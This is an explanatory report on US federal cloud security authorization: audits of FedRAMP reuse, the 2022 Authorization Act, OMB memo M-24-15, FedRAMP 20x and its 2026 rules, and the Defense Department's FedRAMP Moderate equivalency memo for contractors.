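An agency can also trust an existing authorization too much. GAO's 2019 report gives early examples from ten systems. Each authorization package listed the controls that the agency itself had to provide, but nine of the ten agency security plans did not fully describe how the agency had provided them. GAO also checked whether agencies had summarized the test results for their own controls among 24 that it considered critical. They had done so fully for only three systems. The General Services Administration had no summary for 17 controls on one of its systems. An agency may have run the tests anyway, but without a summary the authorizing official cannot know the results.

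The Defense Department's inspector general found a more basic failure among military users of the cloud. Under the department's Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which helps run the department's networks, first authorizes the cloud service. It can require up to 47 controls beyond FedRAMP's, depending on how sensitive the data are. Then the Army, Navy or other component signs its own ATO for the system it will run on the service. Its authorizing official need not repeat FedRAMP's or DISA's work, but must read the results and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable for that system. The required reading includes the 3PAO's annual report, the provider's remediation plan and the monthly monitoring reports, and it continues after the official signs.

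DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) examined two Air Force systems and one each from the Army, Navy and Marine Corps. The five systems ran on three commercial cloud services, all of which had the right FedRAMP and DISA authorizations for the sensitivity of the data. But none of the five authorizing officials had reviewed all the required documents, because they believed that the two earlier authorizations had dealt with the risk.

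The officials gave different explanations. The Army's official did not know about the requirement and thought the review was unnecessary because others had already considered those risks. The Navy's official and one of the Air Force's relied on scans of their own systems, which could not detect weaknesses in the cloud provider's part. The other Air Force official claimed to have read the documents before the first ATO but had no evidence, and had not followed the monitoring reports since. The Marine Corps official had never asked for the documents.

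The auditors read the documents and found vulnerabilities in the cloud services that the officials would not have known about. Had the officials read them, they could have added safeguards or pressed the provider to fix the problems. DoD OIG suspected that the failure was systemic. The auditors did not choose the five systems at random, so the sample cannot establish that, but the failure occurred in all five and was probably not due to chance.

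The department's managers accepted most of the criticism, though not all of it:

- The Army agreed to review its system's ATO and all the supporting documents by the end of April 2023.
- The Navy's chief information officer, who also answered for the Marine Corps, agreed that officials needed better access to the documents and had to review them more carefully. He objected to a separate reevaluation of the Navy system's ATO, since this would happen anyway in the course of reading the documents. The auditors accepted that.
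- The Air Force promised to review its guidance by September 2023 but did not say whether its officials would reconsider the two ATOs, so the auditors left that recommendation unresolved.
- The department's chief information officer pointed to contract clauses that already made the Guide binding. The auditors replied that those clauses bind cloud providers and do nothing to make authorizing officials read.

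DISA objected to the auditors' recommendation that the components "reevaluate" their ATOs. It worried that people would take this as an order to reassess the cloud services, contrary to the department's practice of "do once – reuse many". It suggested asking officials to review the existing documents for risks that might affect their decision. The auditors answered that they had meant exactly this, but they did not change the wording. DISA had a fair point, since a cautious official could easily read "reevaluate" as "retest". Both sides agreed that an official may rely on earlier testing but must still review the documents.

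DISA also argued that an old vulnerability is not always dangerous, because a provider can sometimes contain it without installing a patch. The auditors agreed in principle but found that the providers' remediation plans did not show that containment had reduced the risk.

The same problem can arise long after an agency has signed. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined how the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration oversaw their cloud providers, looking at two systems at each agency. It covered continuous monitoring, plans for responding to security incidents, and service agreements that set performance targets for the provider. Transportation did everything required for both of its systems and State did so for one, but the other five systems had gaps.

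Monitoring was fully in place for only three of the eight systems. For two of the others, one at State and one at the Small Business Administration, the agency could not show that it had reviewed the provider's monitoring reports. Veterans Affairs had reviewed the reports for both of its systems but gave no evidence that it had collected or checked the systems' activity logs, as its own policy requires. As with the Defense audit, the sample was too small to represent the whole government, and staff may sometimes have done work that the records don't show. But without any record of a review, an agency will find it hard to show that it still knows what risk it has accepted.

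GAO made 12 recommendations, five each to Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration and two to State. Veterans Affairs agreed with its five, the Small Business Administration did not comment, and State neither agreed nor disagreed. State told GAO that it now had formal procedures for monitoring the system. GAO kept the related recommendation open because the procedures called for reviews of the provider's reports and State had not shown that it had carried out any.

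## From encouragement to legal presumption and central certification, 2022 to 2026

Until the end of 2022, no law required an agency to give any weight to another agency's FedRAMP package. The 2011 memo made agencies follow FedRAMP's process, and OMB encouraged reuse, but an official could still repeat an assessment without explaining why. The FedRAMP Authorization Act changed this when it became law on December 23, 2022, as part of the annual defense policy bill.

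### A presumption that agencies can rebut

The U.S. Code's *Roles and responsibilities of agencies* provides that the assessment and materials in a FedRAMP package "shall be presumed adequate for use in an agency authorization to operate" a cloud service. This presumption holds until someone gives a good enough reason to set it aside. A provider therefore no longer has to persuade each new agency that its existing assessment is sound, because an agency that wants more than the package provides has to justify the demand.

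An agency can do so on two grounds. Its head may find a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the FedRAMP authorization. OMB's *M-24-15 Section IV. The FedRAMP Authorization Process* gives the example of extra controls to meet specific legal requirements for the agency's use of the system. Alternatively, the agency may find the package "wholly or substantially deficient" as a basis for an authorization, in which case its head must record the reasons in the resulting new package. Neither Congress nor OMB defined how strong a need must be, so much depends on how readily an agency's leaders will sign such a finding.

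The presumption does not change each agency's duty under FISMA to protect its own systems. OMB added that an authorizing official who reuses a package must still issue an authorization. In the storage example, the health agency's official can presume that the 3PAO tested the encryption properly and still refuse to sign because the results show that file names are readable. The refusal requires no finding of demonstrable need, since the agency is not asking the provider for anything, but the agency would need that finding to make the provider encrypt the names.

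The Act also imposes some smaller duties on agencies. Before starting an authorization, an agency must check whether FedRAMP already has one for the service. It must use the existing assessments "to the extent practicable", which gives a reluctant agency some room to avoid using them. It must also send the General Services Administration a copy of each ATO letter based on a FedRAMP authorization. If agencies comply, FedRAMP's counts should become more complete than they were when sending the letters was voluntary.

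All of this expires on December 23, 2027, unless Congress renews it. MeriTalk gives the deadline as the end of fiscal 2027, or September 30, but the US Code sets the later date. OMB ran FedRAMP by memo for eleven years before the Act and could presumably do so again. The presumption would then be a White House policy, which the next administration could withdraw.

### What OMB added in 2024

Young, then OMB's director, issued memo M-24-15 on July 25, 2024, to carry out the Act. Under the memo, the presumption applies only to an agency's use of a service at or below the impact level of the FedRAMP authorization, and only while the provider keeps up with continuous monitoring. The memo also extends the presumption to cloud products built on other cloud products, so reviewers of the newer product should presume that the assessment of the underlying one is adequate.

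The memo allows several kinds of authorization. A single agency can still sponsor a service. A group of agencies can also do so jointly, which resembles the old Joint Authorization Board's approval except that any agencies with similar needs can form the group. FedRAMP's director can sign a "program authorization" for a service that has no sponsor if a number of agencies can reasonably be expected to use it. FedRAMP can also design other routes with the FedRAMP Board's approval.

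Program authorization was the most important change, because companies no longer had to find a sponsor. But a sponsor's signature had also shown later agencies that at least one official had examined the service for a real use and accepted the risk. Under program authorization, the director decides only whether a service is safe enough to carry FedRAMP's label, so the first agency to adopt it has no earlier agency's decision to rely on.

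A new FedRAMP Board replaced the old one. OMB appoints its members, who are federal technology leaders. The Board sets the requirements for authorizations but is not expected to approve individual packages, which had overwhelmed the three departments on the old Board. Under the U.S. Code, it must also periodically review agencies' findings that a package was deficient.

Young required agencies to document why an earlier package fell short, and to inform FedRAMP, whenever they do additional work and issue a new authorization. FedRAMP's director then decides whether the agency's needs justify spending the program's resources on a revised package. These reports could help other agencies, because a deficiency that one agency finds may matter to all of them.

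The memo also discouraged agencies from restricting contracts to companies that already had an authorization. Agencies may make one a condition of award only if enough vendors have one for effective competition, or if an exception to the competition rules applies. Two years later, the Department of Veterans Affairs reminded its staff of this. Edwards (2026), in *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*, describes a July memo telling them not to imply in acquisition documents that a vendor must already have FedRAMP certification to compete or win. Instead, the vendor must meet the security requirements after the award.

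### 20x: measurements in place of narratives

FedRAMP's new powers did not immediately make it faster. By its own account, the program was in crisis when fiscal 2025 began in October 2024. Final authorizations were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, the old Board had shut down unexpectedly for almost a year, and the automation that officials had promised for years had not arrived.

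In March 2025, the General Services Administration announced FedRAMP 20x, which changes what a provider submits as evidence. The traditional route is now called Rev5, after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog of controls. Under Rev5, a provider writes a description of how it implements each control. Under 20x, it must show, mostly through automated checks, that it is achieving a set of outcomes called Key Security Indicators. It supplies the results as structured files that an agency's software can process. A service doesn't need an agency sponsor under 20x.

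The rules for administrator sign-in show the difference. In NIST's catalog, control IA-2(1) requires multi-factor authentication (MFA) for privileged accounts, so a stolen password alone does not let an intruder in. The closest indicator on the list in FedRAMP's *RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* is "Enforcing Phishing-Resistant MFA", which calls for a method that a fake sign-in page cannot capture, such as a physical security key. The entries below on evidence and checking are examples of how a provider might handle the control and the indicator.

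| | Rev5 control | 20x indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, enforced |
| Provider's evidence | Paragraphs in the security plan naming the sign-in product, the accounts it covers and the staff who manage it | Results of an automated query showing how many accounts can sign in without a security key |
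| Assessor's work | Reads the paragraphs, interviews staff and tests a sample of accounts | Checks that the query covers the right accounts and reports them correctly |
| If someone adds an unprotected account in June | The agency may not find out until the next test | The next run of the query should reveal it |

EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity’s Platform as Class C Certified* (2026) reports that Class C providers must repeatedly validate each indicator by at least two automated methods. For the sign-in indicator, one method might check the identity system's settings while another searches the logs for sign-ins that used only a password. Finding such sign-ins would reveal a problem even if the settings looked correct.

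FedRAMP tested the idea publicly in 20x Phase 1. According to its *20x Phase 1 Recap*, companies submitted 26 complete packages between May 30 and August 18, 2025. FedRAMP reviewed only 13 of them in that phase, partly because of higher demand than it expected and a government shutdown that kept it from meeting providers. The successful applicants received pilot authorizations at the Low level.

FedRAMP also counted a record 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025, up from an average of about 27 a year in its first 13 years, and cleared its backlog. The 20x pilot had produced only about a dozen authorizations by then, so more than 130 of the 144 must have come through the old route. This shows that FedRAMP could review conventional packages much faster than it had before.

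### The Consolidated Rules for 2026

FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026 on June 24, putting the requirements for both routes into one document. 20x moved from pilot to general availability. The rules also made official FedRAMP's switch from "authorization" to "certification." The change was smaller than it sounds because the U.S. Code already defined a FedRAMP authorization as a certification.

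Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to the old Low, Moderate and High levels. Class A is new and temporary, and lets an agency try a service while the provider works toward a higher class. FedRAMP (2026) presents the classes as steps, so that a provider can increase its investment as agencies show more interest. Whether the Defense Department accepts Class C for contractors' data is a separate question.

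The rules take effect in stages. The dates below come mainly from FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) and its guidance on the 2026 changes.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 4, 2026 | The rules take effect for new 20x certifications and for agencies |
| August 3, 2026 | FedRAMP starts taking 20x applications for Class A |
| August 10, 2026 | A temporary Rev5 route without a sponsor opens to some providers |
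| August 31, 2026 | FedRAMP starts taking 20x applications for Classes B and C |
| January 1, 2027 | The rules become mandatory for everyone, including holders of Rev5 certifications |
| June 11, 2027 | FedRAMP stops taking applications for new Rev5 certifications |
| December 23, 2027 | The FedRAMP Authorization Act expires unless Congress renews it |
| December 31, 2028 | The rules expire; existing Rev5 certifications stay active at least until then |

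The August 10 route is for companies that had invested in Rev5 and then lost their sponsor, or that held "FedRAMP Ready" status, an older designation that FedRAMP retired in July. As the last two dates show, FedRAMP intends its rules to apply for a year after the statute behind them expires.

Providers have more freedom under the new rules. *Time for a Change*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says they largely define and justify their own security methods. FedRAMP also removed most of the specific values it had set in the Rev5 baselines and told providers to compete on quality. Two Class C services may therefore protect data quite differently, and an agency comparing them will have to read how each provider does it.

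The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* explains that providers must now publish a quarterly report listing accepted vulnerabilities, reported incidents, major changes and the agencies that use the service directly. Providers previously had an hour to report any security incident. The deadline now depends on the class and the expected harm, ranging from 15 minutes for the more serious incidents at Class D to one business day for minor ones at Classes A and B. However, an incident that could affect the confidentiality or integrity of federal data no longer counts as reportable unless it is likely to do so.

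One of the 2026 rules resolves the old conflict between demands for fast patching and for advance notice of every change. A provider can make routine changes without telling anyone, and it reports moderate ones within ten business days of finishing them. Only a "transformative" change, one likely to alter an agency's view of the risk, requires 30 business days' advance notice.

### What the rules require of agencies

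FedRAMP published a preview of the rules in May 2026, and the version for agencies changed considerably before June. In these rules, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

| Matter | May preview | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Existing package | Agencies must use it to make their decision | No such rule |
| Extra demands on a provider | No added security requirements without a demonstrable need | No added information or materials without a demonstrable need and notice to FedRAMP |
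| Choice of Rev5 or 20x | No rule | Agencies must not insist on either without a demonstrable need and notice to FedRAMP |
| Provider's regular reports | Agencies must review each one | Agencies should review each one |
| Joint monitoring plan | Agencies must develop one with the provider | No such rule |

Dropping the first rule probably changes little. The duty to use an existing package now rests on the Act alone, which requires it only to the extent practicable. Oddly, the rule on extra demands is still titled "No Additional Security Requirements", but its new text covers only information and materials. Read literally, it restricts agency requests for another test report but not requests for stronger security controls. The Act covers those by requiring a finding of demonstrable need for added security requirements.

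Young's memo required agencies to report deficiencies when they did more work and issued a new authorization. FedRAMP cites the same part of the memo but goes further, requiring agencies to notify it of every request for additional information. The broader duty is reasonable because a request can delay a provider even if it never leads to a new authorization.

Making the review of providers' reports optional was a mistake. The Defense Department's inspector general and GAO had both found officials who could not show they had kept up with such reports. OMB's Circular still gives agencies a general duty to monitor their systems, but FedRAMP gave up a chance to say plainly what that duty involves.

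The agency-use rules state no penalty for an agency that disobeys them, and nothing in them cancels an ATO that an agency issued after making improper demands. By contrast, FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* warns that providers that do not adjust will lose their certification. FedRAMP can remove a company from its Marketplace, but it has no comparable power over a cabinet department. The Board can review an agency's findings that packages are deficient, and OMB can press the agency to comply, though OMB has disclaimed any power to enforce its guidance. A provider facing an unreasonable demand may therefore find it easier to give in than to complain.

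### Certifications in November 2026

In late October 2026, FedRAMP granted the first full Class C certification under 20x to Perplexity, an AI company that sells a search service. On November 3, Will described the situation as follows.

| Class | Full 20x certifications | Pilot 20x certifications |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | None |
| B | None | 12 |
| C | 1 | About 14 |
| D | None | None |

Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. ChatGPT has a pilot certification at Class C, and Gemini for Government has one at Class B. Certification of an AI product covers the security of the service, not the quality of the model's answers.

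These numbers are small beside the roughly 500 services that FedRAMP had authorized by the start of 2026, nearly all through the old route. More than 17 months passed between the announcement of 20x and the first certification at Class A, the entry level. Most agencies that reuse a package will still be reading a Rev5 one for some time.

The pilot certifications predate the final rules, so they are weaker evidence of what the new process requires. Since October 21, the Marketplace has labeled them to distinguish them from full certifications, according to the FedRAMP (2026) change log. FedRAMP is also preparing pilots for Class D and for a new Class G, which covers cloud services that government bodies offer.

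Perplexity's listing is a first hint of how agencies respond. EconoTimes found that the listing showed three authorizations, while every 20x product in the May listings had one. Perplexity had held a certification of some kind since February, so some of the three may rest on its pilot evidence.

### Outside assessments and other governments

Many cloud companies come to FedRAMP with security certifications from elsewhere. In M-24-15, OMB told FedRAMP to set criteria for accepting widely recognized ones. OMB wanted FedRAMP to use outside assessments instead of new ones and, where appropriate, to let a certification serve as a full FedRAMP authorization.

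In January 2026, FedRAMP proposed in RFC-0022 that a company could get a temporary authorization if it already had an independent assessment under one of six schemes. These included SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on how well a company's controls worked over a period of months; ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security; and CMMC Level 2, from the Defense Department's program for checking contractors. The company would write short explanations linking its existing report to 13 of the security indicators, and no FedRAMP assessor would have to check these explanations.

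The reason was economic. FedRAMP gave the example of a tool that costs $10 a month for each of 500 users. The $60,000 it brings in each year would not pay for one security engineer, let alone a FedRAMP assessment. It also makes little sense for an agency to spend tens of thousands of dollars reviewing a tool that only a few employees will use.

After public comment, FedRAMP narrowed the idea. Its *Initial Outcome from RFC-0022 Leveraging External Frameworks* (March 2026) limited the new route to Class A and started with SOC 2 Type II alone, because agencies already relied on it most often for pilots. A provider has two years from its first Marketplace listing to schedule an assessment for a higher class. FedRAMP stated, "No reciprocity is intended or will be granted in this process."

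Commenters had questioned the quality of SOC 2 audits. FedRAMP acknowledged the concern but said Class A was meant for pilots with little or no risk, after which a provider would need a stricter assessment. The final rules advise agencies not to authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the provider is actively seeking a higher class. This is a sensible use of evidence that FedRAMP only partly trusts, but it falls well short of OMB's suggestion that an outside certification might replace FedRAMP's own.

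State governments rely on FedRAMP's work more readily than FedRAMP relies on theirs. GovRAMP, a nonprofit formerly called StateRAMP, reviews cloud services for state and local governments using the same NIST catalog as FedRAMP, and a provider with a FedRAMP authorization can submit its federal package instead of paying for a new assessment. Each state decides how much weight to give GovRAMP's decisions. In Texas, for example, GovRAMP's "Ready" status qualifies a service for Level 2 of the state's own program, according to *GovRAMP vs FedRAMP*, a guide by the consultancy Elevate.

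Elevate warns companies that a GovRAMP package does not carry over into the federal market. GovRAMP was on FedRAMP's January list of acceptable schemes, and Elevate suggests that GovRAMP status can support a Class A application. But in March FedRAMP named only SOC 2 Type II as its starting point. Even with Class A, the company could not go beyond a pilot.

In 2024, the Defense Department issued a memo on reciprocity among its components. The chief information officer of the department, which the government now calls the Department of War (DoW), publishes the memo together with a Cybersecurity Reciprocity Playbook. The memo gives contractors no right to have their cloud services accepted.

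### Whether faster evidence deserves less trust

An authorizing official has some reason to be wary of a 20x certification. FedRAMP has dropped many of the documents that careful readers relied on. The official instead gets measurements that the provider's own software produces, using methods the provider chose. No sponsoring agency has authorized the service beforehand. An official who will have to answer for a breach may well prefer the longer but familiar paperwork.

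FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, and its chief of staff, Hoesing, argue that the old paperwork offered less assurance than it seemed to. In Fed Gov Today's *FedRAMP 20x Is Recasting Compliance as Continuous Trust*, they describe 20x as a move from point-in-time assessments to persistent assurance, an approach that trusts recent measurements more than older reports.

They are right about anything that changes often. Suppose a 3PAO finds in March that every administrator uses a security key, and in June someone creates an administrator account that needs only a password. Anyone relying on the March report would miss the account until the next annual test, while an automated check can catch it within hours. The old packages also varied in quality.

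A recent measurement can still be incomplete. If a company keeps an unprotected emergency account outside the directory that its software queries, a daily check will wrongly report full protection every time. A second automated method won't help if it reads the same directory. Someone independent has to ask which accounts the check leaves out, as a good human tester would. FedRAMP has kept the independent assessor's role, but assessors won't be required to cover every Class C indicator at least once a year until January 2027.

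Wiley's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* (2026) describes a January FedRAMP proposal to let buyers tell two kinds of certification apart by name. A service would be "Certified" if it had passed an assessment at one point in time and "Validated" if it could prove its security persistently. The final rules use "certification" for both and, in most cases, forbid agencies to require one kind. An official who trusts Rev5 evidence more can therefore require it only if there is a demonstrable need.

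FedRAMP could find out whether agencies trust 20x less than Rev5. Since July 2026, agencies have had to notify it whenever they ask a provider for extra information. If they ask for more from 20x providers than from Rev5 providers of the same class, that would support the skeptics, though some agencies would ask only because the new format is unfamiliar. But FedRAMP will not learn about outright refusals from these notices.

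For now, the case for 20x is strongest at Class C, where providers must combine frequent measurements with independent checks. It is weakest at Class A, where certification can rely on an outside audit whose quality FedRAMP has reason to doubt.

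## What the Defense Department requires of an "equivalent" cloud service, 2016 to 2024

The legal presumption that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate applies to agencies' authorizations, not to a company's own use of the cloud. A machine shop that stores the Navy's drawings of aircraft parts in the cloud does not issue an ATO, so its security duties come from its contract. For work involving covered defense information, the contract includes *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), a standard clause from the Defense Department's purchasing rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS).

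On its own computers, the shop must meet NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 requirements for protecting CUI outside the government. If it wants an outside cloud provider to store, process or transmit the drawings, it must instead meet paragraph (b)(2)(ii)(D) of the clause, under which it must "require and ensure" that the provider meets security requirements "equivalent to" those of the FedRAMP Moderate baseline. It must also ensure that the provider complies with the clause's rules on reporting and investigating cyber incidents. A separate clause covers clouds that contractors run on the government's behalf.

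### Seven years without a definition

A final rule, the Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016), added the cloud requirement to the clause on October 21, 2016. Neither the rule nor the clause defined "equivalent". In reply to a public comment that assumed any FedRAMP-compliant provider would qualify, the department said the provider had to meet the Moderate level, because Low was not enough for covered defense information.

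When another commenter asked the department to confirm that contractors were not responsible for their cloud providers' compliance, it replied that they were. Contractors had this responsibility from 2016 on, although Ignyte, a compliance company, later described the 2023 memo on equivalency as shifting it from providers to contractors.

The 2016 rule also required a contractor to send the department's chief information officer, within 30 days of winning a contract, a list of the NIST 800-171 requirements that it or its cloud provider had not yet implemented. The department dropped this duty for contracts awarded from October 2017. The rule also called for the provider to meet the equivalent of the Moderate baseline at the time of award, so it was never clear what should happen to a contractor whose list showed that its provider fell short.

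In its July 2020 answers to contractors' questions, the Department of Defense (2020) explained why it wanted the Moderate baseline for outside clouds when NIST 800-171 was enough for a contractor's own systems. NIST had written 800-171 to suit companies of every size, and had left out requirements for automation and for keeping systems available. A cloud provider with many customers did not need those allowances. NIST also had not designed 800-171 for the extra risks of handing data to an outside cloud.

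The same answers let the contractor judge whether a cloud service was equivalent. A contractor could check a service "in the same way the contractor would normally ensure any services or product" met its needs. The simplest solution was a service that FedRAMP had approved at Moderate. If that was impossible, the contractor could use a similar service that FedRAMP had not approved, as long as the provider could show the contractor that it was equivalent. The department did not ask for an independent assessor or a particular set of documents.

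This flexibility arose because some cloud companies had at first kept contractors off their FedRAMP-authorized systems, understanding the authorization to cover only government customers. A contractor might have been unable to buy the authorized version of a service. By 2020, the department reported, this was no longer much of a problem, but the looser test remained.

The Defense Contract Management Agency's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), which checks contractors' security, had to apply the test. David McKeown, then the department's chief information security officer, told Federal News Network that DIBCAC had found the meaning of FedRAMP equivalency unclear. He recalled that the department had not known how to treat one company that had a 3PAO assessment but did not meet all 110 requirements of NIST 800-171.

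There is little other public evidence of what DIBCAC encountered. Secureframe's *FedRAMP Equivalency for CMMC* (2026) describes contractors who for years assumed that a provider's claim of equivalency was sufficient. Ignyte alleges that some providers let their security slip after achieving equivalency, or lied about it, but names no cases. Both companies sell compliance products. Grant Schneider, a former federal chief information security officer, said when the memo came out that he would love to know what had prompted it. The record contains much better evidence of confusion about the standard than of widespread cheating.

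### The memo of December 2023

McKeown signed the memo defining equivalency on December 21, 2023, and the department published it on January 2, 2024 (Edwards, 2024, *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Moderate Equivalency for Cloud Service Offerings*). The memo took effect immediately. The wording of the contract clause stayed the same, so contractors with existing contracts faced a much stricter reading of "equivalent," a term they had already agreed to.

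If a contractor chooses a service that the FedRAMP Marketplace lists as authorized at Moderate or High, it does not need to validate the baseline controls any further, as Ankura's *DOD Issues Memo on FedRAMP Requirements for Defense Contractors* explains. A service that FedRAMP lists as "Ready" or "In Process" must still prove equivalency, according to Schellman's *FedRAMP Moderate Equivalency for Cloud Service Providers Explained* (2024).

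The central requirement for any service without an authorization is "100 percent compliance with the latest FedRAMP moderate security control baseline", as quoted in Summit 7's *FedRAMP Memo*. A FedRAMP-recognized 3PAO must test the service to establish this compliance. Schellman, itself an assessor, puts the baseline at 323 controls and interprets the rule as allowing no findings. Because the service must meet the latest baseline, an unchanged service can lose its equivalency if FedRAMP adds a control that the provider does not have.

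A 3PAO must revalidate the service's compliance every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *No Longer Cloudy* (2024), a summary for the law firm's clients.

The provider must also give the contractor a body of evidence, largely the documents in a traditional FedRAMP authorization package, with many attachments. For example, the security plan must come with an incident response plan, an inventory and a matrix showing that no one person holds too many powers. The test report must include the results of penetration tests, in which the assessor tries to break into the system. The provider scans its databases, servers and web pages every month, and the 3PAO validates the scans once a year.

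In Federal News Network's *DoD’s new memo puts stricter requirements on cloud providers*, Schneider doubted that the paperwork would be a problem, since the documents were much the same as those in any security package, but he said full compliance might be hard to reach. A provider that fell short would have to decide whether keeping its defense customers was worth the work of closing the remaining gaps.

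McKeown's account of the memo was considerably milder than its text. In his interview, he said the department would give credit for any of the 110 requirements that a 3PAO found a cloud met, and the contractor would handle the rest using a responsibility matrix. He said the department had never meant to demand every security control "on the face of the earth."

The memo differs from McKeown's description. It measures a service against the Moderate baseline, which is about three times as long as the list of 110 requirements, and gives no partial credit. A responsibility matrix can assign the customer tasks it is able to do, such as choosing who may open a file, but the customer cannot patch the provider's servers. McKeown acknowledged the confusion and planned a call with industry about it, but a contractor facing an assessment would be unwise to rely on his description instead of the memo.

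### Which open weaknesses are allowed

The rule on remediation plans causes the most confusion. The body of evidence must include a plan, but the memo forbids its usual use, which is to postpone fixing weaknesses found in an assessment. The provider must fix everything the 3PAO finds during its assessment, and the 3PAO must confirm the fixes, before the service counts as equivalent. Weaknesses found during the ordinary running of the service may go into an "operational" remediation plan and stay open while the provider works on them. A 2024 slide presentation for the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), a trade group, also describes the plan as being for continuous monitoring only.

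Some such exception was unavoidable, because no large cloud service could stay equivalent for long if every unpatched flaw ended its equivalency. Researchers publish new software flaws every day, and every large service has some that it has not yet patched.

The distinction can still lead to different treatment of flaws that pose the same danger to the drawings. Suppose the 3PAO finds in March that a provider has missed a security patch on one server. The service isn't equivalent until the provider installs the patch and the 3PAO has checked it. If the provider's own scan finds the same problem on another server in April, after the assessment closes, the provider can record the flaw, set a date for fixing it, and remain equivalent in the meantime.

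The passages Ignyte quotes from the memo on operational plans set no deadline for repairs. The annual assessment provides a rough one, since a 3PAO that returned the following March and found the second server still unpatched would presumably record a finding. Ignyte also says that only weaknesses in certain groups of controls, such as training and maintenance, may go into an operational plan. It quotes nothing from the memo to support this, so a provider should check before relying on it.

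### Who does what

Suppose the machine shop wants to keep its drawings in a cloud-based design program. Ankura points out that many such engineering programs have no FedRAMP authorization because federal agencies do not buy them. The shop therefore has to use the equivalency route, which divides the work as follows.

| | Before the shop uses the program | While the shop uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Puts every Moderate control in place, fixes what the 3PAO finds and hands over the body of evidence | Scans monthly, keeps the operational plan current and tells the shop about incidents |
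| 3PAO | Tests the controls and confirms that the provider has fixed every finding | Repeats the assessment each year |
| Contractor | Checks the evidence, confirms that the provider has an incident response plan and approves the program for its own use | Makes sure the provider follows the plan, and reports incidents to the department |
| DIBCAC | Gives no approval | Reviews the evidence when it assesses the shop |

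The contractor has the hardest job relative to its means. The memo makes it responsible for validating, before DIBCAC arrives, that the evidence meets the standard. An agency has an authorizing official and a security staff to do this work, while a contractor with 30 employees may have one person who looks after the computers.

That person can check that the assessor is on FedRAMP's list of recognized 3PAOs and that the test report is less than a year old, covers the program the shop is buying, and shows no open findings. But a small contractor can hardly judge whether the 3PAO tested 323 controls properly, so in practice it relies on the assessor, whom the provider normally pays.

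The shop also has to manage some settings itself, and DIBCAC and the assessors need the customer responsibility matrix to see which ones. The Department of Defense limited this work in its 2020 answers. If a provider leaves part of a FedRAMP control to the customer, the contractor has to act only if the control corresponds to a requirement in NIST 800-171, and then has to meet only that requirement. The department otherwise assumed that a service authorized at Moderate or equivalent satisfied 800-171, but it still assessed and scored the customer's settings.

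The other half of the cloud paragraph, on incidents, applies whether or not a service has a FedRAMP authorization. Suppose an intruder copies the shop's drawings from the provider's servers. Under the clause, the shop must:

- look for evidence of which data, machines and accounts the intruder reached, and report to the department within 72 hours of discovering the incident;
- send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center;
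- preserve images of the affected systems, with the relevant monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report;
- give the department access to further information or equipment if forensic investigators need it, and supply material for a damage assessment if the department decides to make one.

The shop cannot do most of this alone because the affected servers belong to the provider, so it needs the provider's commitment in advance. The department observed in 2020 that some providers explicitly supported these duties, some explicitly did not, and others left customers to supplement the service themselves. A contractor that checks only the FedRAMP Marketplace could find after a break-in that its provider has deleted the evidence and has no obligation to help.

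If the provider fails, the department will hold the contractor responsible, because its contract is with the contractor. Ankura warns that the department may withhold payment, decline to extend the contract or terminate it. The Justice Department can also sue under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that make false claims for federal money. In 2021, it began an initiative to use that law against contractors that break their cybersecurity promises.

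### Why an authorized service may have open weaknesses

A provider with a FedRAMP authorization can keep operating with a known weakness if it lists the weakness in its remediation plan and stays within the limits in FedRAMP's guidance. If fixing a weakness would interfere with the service, the provider can ask to leave it in place as an "operational requirement". FedRAMP will not approve this for a high-risk weakness, though the provider can take steps to lower the risk. An approved weakness still counts as an open risk, and the provider must reassess it periodically. A provider needs no approval to wait for another company's patch, but it must reduce any high risk to moderate in the meantime.

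An agency's authorizing official makes this possible by reading the list of weaknesses and accepting the risk in an ATO. No official does so for an equivalent service, so the memo does not allow any weakness found in the assessment to remain open.

Two hypothetical design programs each have 320 of 323 controls in place, or 99.1%. They have the same three gaps: neither provider has tested its recovery plan this year, some staff at each have missed their security training, and both keep activity logs for less time than the baseline requires. One program has a FedRAMP Moderate authorization because the farm agency sponsored it, while the other has no agency customers and is seeking equivalency.

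| | Authorized program | Program seeking equivalency |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in place | 320 of 323 | 320 of 323 |
| Decision on the three gaps | The farm agency's official accepts them for now | No official is in a position to accept them |
| Remediation plan | Lists the gaps, with dates for fixing them | Cannot be used for gaps the 3PAO found |
| What the provider must do next | Fix the gaps by the dates in the plan | Fix all three and have the 3PAO confirm it |
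| May the machine shop store its drawings there now? | Yes, if the provider also accepts the incident duties | No |

According to Ankura, the memo imposes a standard that authorized services do not necessarily meet. A provider seeking equivalency could fail with 322 controls in place, while an authorized provider could have fewer than 320 and keep its authorization if its official allowed it.

The farm agency's acceptance is a weak reason for treating the two programs so differently. Its official accepted the gaps for a program holding planting guides. Short-lived logs do little harm there, since nobody is likely to spend months secretly stealing planting guides. A foreign intelligence service might well spend months stealing aircraft drawings, and if the logs are gone when the shop discovers the intrusion, it may never learn what the intruder took. No official weighed that risk, yet the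 shop may use the authorized program. An agency in the same position would have to sign its own ATO before using the program, but a contractor does not.

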